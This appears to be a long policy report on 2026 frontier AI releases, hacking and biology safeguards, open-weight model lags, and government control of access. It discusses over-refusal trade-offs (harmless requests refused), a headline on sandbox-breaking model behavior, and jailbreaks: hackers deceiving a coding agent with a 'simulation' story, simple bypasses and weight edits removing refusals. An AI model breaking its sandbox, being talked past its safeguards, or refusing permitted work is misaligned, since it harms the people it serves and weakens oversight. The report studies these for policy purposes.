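Anthropic kept the arrangement it had introduced in June, offering one underlying model as two products. On September 1 it released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Version 5.2 of both followed on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programs.

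Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research, and still sends blocked requests to an older model, now Opus 5 for biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60 percent in cybersecurity and 40 percent in biology. Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust. If Anthropic is right, more than half of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary.

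Some companies can now use Mythos without verification. Claude Enterprise customers get Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws and tracks the repairs, but they cannot give the model whatever instructions they like.

On November 17, eight days after Anthropic loosened its blocks, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, a lighter model for everyday work, and rated both Critical for hacking. In a test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5 percent of attempts and Sol in 50.5 percent, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its default limits stricter as a result. The company acknowledged that this restricts some legitimate research and makes both models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security tasks.

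None of these accounts of the November releases mentions a request from the US government. Help Net Security lists the UK's AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR as outside testers of Anthropic's new model, but no American agency. In June, however, Anthropic had promised designated government testers early access to models with new abilities relevant to national security, so officials probably saw the model and may have commented on it privately.

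| Release in 2026 | What the public got | What stayed reserved | Known part of US officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, June 26 | Nothing until July 9 | All three models, for 13 days | Asked for the limit and gave feedback on customers |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | The model, minus exploit writing and some biology | Fuller help for Daybreak members and vetted biology organizations | Reviewed the model before release |
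| Claude Fable 5.2, November 9 | The model, minus exploit writing, penetration testing and most biology research | Mythos 5.2, for verified organizations | No known request |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November 17 | Both models, with stricter limits on hacking | Higher-risk security help | No known request |

### What the public can use at the end of 2026

Paying customers get the strongest models these two companies sell, except on the blocked subjects. A novelist or an accountant therefore loses almost nothing by using Fable.

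One Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days. The resulting system starts on a laptop and has a windowed interface, a login screen and network drivers. A similar team of agents took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) also describes three electronic devices that the model designed with a circuit board company, all of which worked without electrical changes. Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

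These models have also become cheaper to use for ordinary work. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks with many steps, at less than a third of the cost. Sol costs developers a quarter as much as Astra. OpenAI's everyday model now has a level of hacking ability that the company first found in its best model less than four months earlier, though filters restrict access to it.

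Companies do not block every ability they consider dangerous. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rates "High" for its ability to help improve AI systems. According to Infobae, OpenAI responded with safeguards on its own use of the model, including better isolation of its research systems and a central control room that can stop the model's tasks. For customers, hacking and biology remain the main blocked subjects.

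The reserved security models offer more, but how much more depends on the task. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent of the flaws in a test drawn from 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3 percent, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that the two were roughly equal on its other security tests. Mozilla saw a larger difference in scans of Firefox, where Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1.

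OpenAI went further by training a model for security work, GPT-6 Cyber, which it gave to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers in November. The model found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reports from CyberScoop and TechCrunch. The two outlets describe its work on Linux differently. CyberScoop reported exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, while TechCrunch reported a $1.2 million search that prepared patches for 948 potential issues. OpenAI says the model beats GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse.

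### The cost of blocking by subject

Filters that judge a request by its subject are harder to get around by lying. In August, hackers told the coding agent Cursor that a break-in was only a simulation and used it to attack seven companies. Anyone can invent such a story, and a model has no way to check it. A filter that blocks exploit writing whatever the explanation gives people little reason to lie, but it also blocks honest penetration testers.

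Astra's safeguards stop a lot of legitimate security work. OpenAI chose the tasks in its Daybreak comparison to check that the safeguards leave room for useful defense, but the public version completed only about one in 40 of the exploit tasks. A small security firm that suspects a flaw in a client's software can ask Astra to find and patch it, but will rarely get help proving that an attacker could use it. Without that proof, the firm may struggle to persuade the client to fix the flaw before others.

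Daybreak reduces the harm for those it admits, and OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part. Some researchers complain that even the Blue tier leaves them behind attackers who use downloadable models with the safeguards removed. The public also benefits indirectly, since anyone who installs the next Firefox update gets the security fixes that GPT-6 Cyber made possible. This helps users of well-known software more than users of obscure programs that no Daybreak member examines.

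Interruptions also affect people who do no security work. OpenAI warned before Astra's launch that its monitoring could pause or stop tasks with no apparent connection to hacking, especially long ones. In ChatGPT and Codex, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the models with requests it thought they should refuse and with harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2 percent of the first kind and Astra refused 82.9 percent. But Astra also refused 4.7 percent of the harmless requests, up from 1 percent.

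Whether that was a good trade depends on how rare dangerous requests are. If there is one for every 1,000 harmless ones, and both kinds resemble SecureBio's, Astra refuses about 220 more harmless requests for each additional dangerous one it refuses. Those refusals may be worth accepting if the dangerous request could contribute to an epidemic and the harmless ones only delay a student by a few minutes. They are harder to justify for a drug researcher who asks borderline questions all day. Everyday questions are probably easier to recognize as harmless than SecureBio's, so the real ratio may be better. However, refusing a dangerous request doesn't always prevent an attack, because many of the people making such requests would never have succeeded and some will find the answer elsewhere.

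The blocked help can be valuable to experts. Anthropic gave teams of specialists 16 hours to work with Mythos 5.2 on difficult research problems, one of which involved viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, according to Anthropic's safety document, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model saved experts a good deal of reading and calculation without giving them a plan that graders thought likely to work. That makes the immediate danger look smaller, and biologists who must use Fable may be missing less than the 15-day estimate implies.

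## Kimi K3 and other models that anyone can download

The filters on Fable and Astra matter less to someone who can download a comparable model and run it without them. Chinese companies make most of the strongest downloadable models. On July 16, 2026, two weeks after Claude Fable 5 returned, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI introduced one of them, Kimi K3, and promised to publish its weights by July 27. According to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), Moonshot described K3 as performing "competitively" with Fable 5, then the most advanced model on general sale. Moonshot also charged much less than its American rivals.

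K3 has 2.7 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.7 terabytes of memory, roughly a hundred times what a good laptop has, so most people would use K3 through a company that hosts it. Within three days demand had overwhelmed Moonshot's own computers, and the company stopped taking new subscribers, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Because Moonshot had published the weights, other companies could take on some of those customers, and neither Moonshot nor any government could switch the model off.

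### K3 against the best US models

K3 scored close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, but its hacking ability was much weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI (2026) tested it together and published the results a week after the launch. The overall ExploitBench score for the US models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, is included for comparison.

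| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, tasks that ended in full control of the program | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Simulated attack on a company network, step reached | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

ExploitBench gives credit for each stage on the way to controlling a program, so K3 could earn a third of the points without finishing an exploit. A human expert would need around 20 hours to take over the simulated network, which has about 20 computers. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten tries, and the two best US models completed it six and seven times. But nobody defends the simulated network, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. The evaluators concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company on its own if someone told it to and gave it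 a way in.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The evaluators had switched off the safeguards on the US models to measure their full ability, so the table compares K3 with versions that the public cannot use. A would-be attacker with an ordinary ChatGPT account gets Astra with its safeguards on, which almost never writes exploits. For this person, K3 may well be more useful, even though it is a much weaker model.

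K3 was also weak in mathematics, and The Decoder suggested that both gaps could come from distillation. That would make some sense for hacking, because Fable 5 refuses to write exploits, so a company that trained on its answers would find few to copy.

### How many months behind

Evaluators usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months. They find the closed model whose scores an open model matches and count the time between the two releases.

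AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, measured the lag for GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI gave the network result less weight because it had fewer tests of that kind, and warned that the estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

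On August 14 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and Anthropic tested its ability to write exploits. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, but all failed against Claude's.

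Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had an interest in alarming people about it. But CAISI's own assessment also found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, about four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

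Other groups found somewhat different lags. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026. Barry applied Epoch AI's method to hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measured how long human experts need for the tasks a model can do and put open models 5.7 months behind on hacking, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. *SoK* (2026), a November review of research on AI and software flaws, found a typical lag of eight months across 12 security benchmarks.

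| Evaluator | Lag in general ability | Lag in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | not measured | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, July | about 6 months | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, May and October | 4 months | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, spring | not measured | 5.7 months |
| *SoK*, November | not measured | 8 months (range 5.4 to 10) |

The evidence is mixed on whether the gap is larger for hacking than for general ability. Epoch AI's figures and K3 both suggest that it is, but CAISI (2026) found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which resembled a US model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in hacking. The answer probably depends on what each company trains its model to do.

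General ability is also hard to measure. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. It concluded that the public ones understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch AI's four-month estimate would eliminate the difference between the lag in general work and the lag in hacking.

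### Other models with Mythos-level skills

Some critics of the limits on Mythos argued that other companies already sold models with the same ability. Their best evidence came from AISI, which on April 30 published results for GPT-5.5, a model open to the public. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent on expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos. By July, CAISI had counted four publicly released closed models that had completed the simulated network attack.

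Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains why such comparisons misled people. Two versions of Mythos Preview were in circulation, and GPT-5.5 was close to the early one, not the much stronger one that Glasswing partners received in April. Several older tests were also too easy to distinguish the two models. On a combined index of about 15 benchmarks, GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend, and the April version of Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead, with a plausible range of three to 13.

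Those benchmarks mostly test writing exploits. The evidence for a leap in finding flaws is weaker. In May, 21 large organizations recorded serious vulnerabilities at more than three times their 2025 level. But Glasswing partners also had a great deal of free computing, and with that much, earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. The startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

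By June, the public could buy or download models that were good at finding flaws, but Mythos was still clearly ahead at turning those flaws into attacks. Anthropic could therefore be right that other models matched what Amazon's researchers had got out of Fable 5, and officials could also be right that the underlying model had no equal. The officials' claim held for open models until August. For closed models it was already doubtful in June, when OpenAI's specialized GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

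### What a limit can delay

These lags restrict what a ceiling can achieve. Suppose a company finishes a closed model in month 0, a government limit on it begins in month m, and an equally capable open model appears in month L. The limit then delays anyone able to use the open model by at most L minus m months, however long it stays in place. If officials lift it before month L, the delay is the length of the limit.

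Published lags are measured from the closed model's release, but the formula counts from when the company finished building it. The America First Policy Institute estimates that these are about two months apart, so L is the published lag plus two months. The first two rows below use the ends of AISI's range, and the third uses the typical lag from *SoK*.

| Published lag | L | Longest delay if the limit begins on the planned release day (m = 2) | Longest delay if officials withdraw the model two months after release (m = 4) |
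|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 | 4 months | 2 months |
| 7 months | 9 | 7 months | 5 months |
| 8 months | 10 | 8 months | 6 months |

If the limit begins on the planned release day, the two months cancel out and the published lag needs no adjustment. The limits of summer 2026 were far shorter than that lag. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days and GPT-5.6 was held back for 13, and no open model caught up with either in hacking during that time. A year-long limit would lose most of its effect on determined attackers well before it ended.

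Mythos Preview is a real example, although Anthropic set that limit itself. Glasswing partners received the model on April 7. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after announcing it, which puts their release around August 28, so the head start lasted nearly five months. Anthropic's disclosure policy allows a flaw to stay secret for up to 135 days, so one reported on April 7 could stay secret until about a week before the weights came out. A flaw reported after mid-April that used the full 135 days would still have been secret when they were released.

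GLM-5.3 also made the delay between publishing a patch and installing it more dangerous. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model worked out the flaws behind them and built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. This worked for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Another month's head start helps developers little if they publish the resulting fixes weeks before users can install them.

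Withholding a whole model also denies it to people who don't want it for hacking. If open models match its general ability after about four months but take six or seven to match its hacking ability, then in the last few months the limit still hampers hackers, but ordinary customers can already get comparable help from a Chinese company. Those customers may not return, since the open model can be cheaper. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Blocking only hacking avoids most of this loss, because customers can keep using the new model for ordinary tasks such as sales forecasts.

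The calculation assumes that a limit would not change when open models arrive. If Chinese companies do learn from American models' answers, keeping a model off the market also gives them less to copy, which increases L. A limit would then provide more time than the table shows.

The lag also varies from person to person. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the effects of withholding open weights, distinguishes the time between two releases from the time a particular attacker needs to switch models or turn one into a working attack. A criminal group with rented servers might switch in a day. Someone with only a home computer might wait up to a year for a version small enough to run, judging by a 2025 estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. As with the satellite images of Iran, the people the limit is meant to stop are often the ones best able to find a substitute.

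How much an attacker can do with a model also depends on skill. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* describes a model that found all nine target flaws when it used tools that experts had spent months building, and none when it worked alone. This could support limits on access, because the typical attacker does not have those tools. But the paper argues that governments worry most about state-backed groups and organized criminals, who can build such tools, and that anyone can use the tools once somebody publishes them.

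### Whether limits should cover open weights

On June 16, four days after the order that took Fable 5 offline, Z.ai released GLM-5.2. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reported that the shutdown had made customers doubt the reliability of American AI. People who think that limits mainly handicap American companies would have expected this. Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian told Axios, in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), that the chiefs of US labs would have little reason to lobby against open models unless they saw them as a serious competitive threat.

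Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in that summer, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai made a similar case for GLM-5.3, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have strong defensive tools, not only the few customers that makers of closed models approve.

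Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, went furthest, arguing in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. He expected that existing trends would have sped up, with more break-ins but no catastrophe. By then, GLM-5.3 had been available to download for over a month without much visible harm.

A run of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous and that "fine" might understate the turbulence ahead. He pointed out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack, since somebody still has to lure victims to the malicious page. The surge in disclosures can't settle the question, because defenders using AI produce disclosures too.

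Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, worries more about models that criminals can run in private than about those hosted by American companies. No company monitors someone running GLM-5.2 on a rented server, and that person could use it at every stage of a break-in, from getting into a network to staying hidden there. On this view, a ceiling on American hosted models would leave the greater danger in place.

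Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk, told The Next Web that companies "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned about open models with near-frontier hacking skills three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that warning because it sells closed models, but the warning could still be right.

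The US government has so far not restricted open-weight models. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised President Joe Biden's administration against restrictions because the evidence did not yet justify them. The agency wanted the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. CAISI now does some of that monitoring by testing open models after release. The review framework of August 2026 reportedly exempts these models, so developers do not have to submit them before release.

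Some members of Congress have targeted Chinese models. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with its R1 model, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology developed in China. That June, a bipartisan group proposed the No Adversarial AI Act, which would keep federal agencies from using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Of the two bills, only Hawley's would affect what ordinary people use, and an import ban is unlikely to deter someone who wants the software to commit a crime.

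Because few people can run a model as large as K3 themselves, officials could instead forbid American hosting companies to offer it. That would stop most ordinary users from using it, since they would not look for a host abroad, but attackers probably would. The rule would also take cheap tools from the small security teams that Z.ai says it wants to help, so officials would need better evidence of harm than a benchmark score to justify it.

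### Limits set in China

Chinese companies have begun to limit their own open models. Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company needed two more weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards before publishing the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners had the model during that time. The delay was one day longer than the one the White House requested from OpenAI for GPT-5.6. But users can remove the safeguards once they have the weights. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's refusals by editing its weights, and that it still performed most normal tasks.

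Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October. This method is harder to undo. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent on the company's own hacking test, while a similar version trained without these precautions scored 90.5 percent. The public version still did better than K3, so the filtering slowed the improvement but didn't stop it.

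Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That limit rises whenever a rival such as OpenAI or Anthropic builds a model that is better at hacking, so Moonshot can then publish a stronger model without breaking its promise.

The Chinese government may go further. A week before Moonshot's announcement, it sought public comment on draft export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. If officials read the second category to include the weights of general-purpose models, they could keep a model like GLM-5.3 from reaching the rest of the world, which no American order can do.

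## Who can use the models withheld from the public

Anyone with the hardware can run a downloadable model, but the owner of a hosted model decides who can use it. Under the limits of 2026, AI companies' own staff, US government agencies and selected organizations could use models that the public could not. Allied governments spent much of the year seeking the same access. Canada and Japan gained it at the start of June, ten days before the June 12 order affected them.

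### Staff, agencies and selected companies

An AI company's employees use a new model before anyone else, and they can use it without the filters that customers get. Before GPT-6 Astra went on sale, for example, OpenAI's experts used it to produce a working browser attack in 29 hours. Paying customers still can't get that kind of help, though for most other work they got the same model a few weeks after OpenAI's staff.

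AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) warned that companies would have growing reasons to keep their best models to themselves. A model that speeds up AI research helps its owner build the next model, and selling it would help rivals do the same. By then, OpenAI had built a model that performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad and planned to withhold it for months. Companies do not always withhold models that could help rivals, however. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra even though it rates the model "High" for helping to improve AI systems.

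Models that companies withhold can also be leaked or stolen. AI Frontiers describes a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND, on which level 5 should stop the world's best attackers. Google said that its Gemini 2.5 model was in line with level 2. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), thinks companies still could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, a hostile government could steal a model that a ceiling keeps from friendly governments.

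The June 2 executive order lets US government testers use a model before other partners do, and the NSA was using Mythos by April. HSF Kramer cites an Associated Press report that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. In 2025 Anthropic also introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that refuse fewer requests involving classified material. According to HSF Kramer, the government has since proposed contract terms that would let it use the AI tools it buys however it likes.

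An intelligence agency may want early access to a new model for a reason that has little to do with defense. In *Cut Off*, an essay written before the June order, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht suggests that an agency with a stock of secret software flaws would want to know which of them the model can find, so it could use those flaws before anyone repaired them. Leicht is speculating, and no public evidence shows that the NSA delayed a model for this reason. But the NSA's director decides which models the government review covers, so the agency influences a process it could benefit from.

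Selected companies gained access to withheld models through Project Glasswing, the government's June 26 list of approved organizations, or OpenAI's Daybreak program. Security teams and biologists can now apply for Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos 5.2, which gives them a narrow advantage over the public Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the two are the same underlying model, so their scores differ only on tasks where Fable's filters step in. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Mythos scored 75.3 percent and Fable 74.6 percent. In cybersecurity, Anthropic lists scores only for Mythos. For a bank, Mythos is therefore much better than Fable for testing its own defenses but hardly better for writing reports.

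### Canada, Japan, the UK and the EU before June 12

Until June, the British government was the only known body outside the United States with access to Mythos, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the Financial Times. Britain's AISI had tested the model before Anthropic announced it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was interested in offering Mythos to other allied governments to help defend democracies.

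Canada at first accepted having to wait for access. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, met Anthropic in April and called working with defenders first "the responsible path", according to Global News' *Canada’s AI minister says Anthropic withholding Mythos is ‘responsible’* (2026). On June 2 he announced that the government had joined Glasswing and had access to Mythos through its cyber security center. Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026) reports that he would not say which Canadian companies also had access.

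Japan got its promise of access from the US government. On a visit in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Japanese government and financial institutions would have Anthropic's Mythos within two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic’s latest AI*, though it took nearly three. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said it was "unacceptable" for the country's financial institutions to fall behind those of other countries, according to Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*. Jiji Press's *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026) also quotes her as "very grateful". Bessent promised access two weeks after the White House had objected to Anthropic's own plan for a longer list of organizations with access.

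In late May Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and on June 1 the European Commission described its meetings with the company as productive, according to CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access*. The two sides had not yet settled the terms of access, including how much of European systems Anthropic could see while ENISA used the model.

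The June 12 order then treated allied agencies like any other foreign persons. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported that two weeks later the US government let Anthropic resume supplying Mythos 5 to some "trusted" US firms. Foreign partners were still waiting for access.

| | Access before June 12 | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
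| Canada | Government, from June 2 | Lost Mythos 5 on June 12; had no Mythos 5.1 at its September launch |
| Japan | Government and several financial institutions, from early June | Lost Mythos 5 on June 12; had no Mythos 5.1 at its September launch |
| United Kingdom | AISI, from before the April announcement | Could not test Mythos 5.1 in September; Washington dropped its objection in October |
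| European Union | An offer to ENISA, without agreed terms | ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, without Mythos 5.1 |

Ordinary people abroad fared better than their governments. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on the same day, July 1.

### Carney's lesson and Europe's wait

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded two days after the order, on a visit to Ireland before the G7 summit in France. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said, but Canada would be doing something wrong if it failed to "build out and diversify" (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Canada’s Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence*). He compared the danger to the 2008 financial crisis, in which connected institutions shared the same weaknesses, and called for "redundancy and diversity" in AI (Erkul Dayanc, 2026, *Canadian premier warns AI export ban shows risks of reliance*).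 In a July interview, Solomon argued that Canada should have its own digital alternatives (Nichols, 2026, *Q&A*).

Carney's mild tone is understandable, because his government had little to gain from a public fight over a model it had used for ten days. More than 70 percent of Canada's exports go to the United States, and the free trade agreement between the two countries and Mexico was up for renewal.

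Banks in Japan kept working with American suppliers. In August, *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026) described partnerships with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI had also given Japan's major banks GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, so they had a second option. This is a modest version of the redundancy Carney wanted, although all the suppliers are American and one order could cover them all.

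European leaders met Amodei and Trump at the G7 summit but did not discuss the order, according to Louise Marie Hurel's essay for RUSI. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic's partners first received it. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the agency would not get the newer Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra. By then, anyone could already download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with skills similar to those of Mythos 5.

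### Britain loses its early look, then gets it back

Anthropic left AISI out of the testing when it released Mythos 5.1 on September 1. It was the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and British officials saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter in which AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the United States had the model. This implies that Canada, Japan and the EU were also excluded.

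Later in September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until US testers had finished with them. A senior official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. This would be consistent with the policy if US testers had finished with Astra before AISI received it, but neither government has published the testing dates.

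Washington reversed course by October 11, after private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, citing The Telegraph, reports that American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. That access seems to have continued, because AISI was among the outside testers of Anthropic's November models.

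Butcher reports that Narayan planned amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would tighten the rules on how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches, and that the British government wanted to use frontier AI to defend its own departments. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Narayan also argued Britain should develop more of the technology itself. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the country to be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, although it still depends on American permission to test the models those standards would cover. He plans to make the standards the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency next year.

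### Moving the decision out of ordinary politics

Hurel calls what happened in June securitization, a term from security studies. Officials describe an issue as an existential threat, and the threat then justifies exceptional measures that a small circle can take with less debate and disclosure than usual. She accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention, but she objects that a few people decide who may use the models, on terms outsiders cannot see.

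She compares the American order with the EU's AI Act. Articles 91 and 92 of the act let the EU's AI Office request documents from developers and evaluate their models, and companies can read those rules before the office contacts them. The American review starts from a classified threshold, so developers and allied governments cannot work out in advance which models it covers. The European approach has problems too, because companies are reluctant to open their models to a regulator. That may be one reason Anthropic negotiated with ENISA, which does not enforce the act.

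The dispute over AISI closely fits Hurel's description. An unnamed official explained the policy to a reporter, a minister lobbied behind the scenes, and the public learned of the reversal from a newspaper. Ordinary politics continued in 2026, as members of Congress demanded evidence for the June order and a customer sued, but only after the decision had been made. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then lifted the order without publishing the evidence. Officials can fairly answer that a detailed account of what a model can break would help attackers, but they could still publish the conditions on which an ally may test a model.

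Hurel also worries that governments arguing over access to the newest model may neglect duller work, such as better login systems and protection against phishing. This is harder to confirm. The executive order that Trump signed on June 2 also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, so the administration was working on both at once, although it had proposed cutting the budget of its main cybersecurity agency.

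### Concentrated power and secret partner lists

The Stimson Center is concerned about who gains from restrictions. Each restriction leaves fewer organizations with direct experience of the strongest models, which makes it harder for outsiders to check what companies and officials say about them. Small firms have to compete with weaker tools. Officials can also use their control over access to punish a company that displeases them, a possibility the Center takes seriously because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

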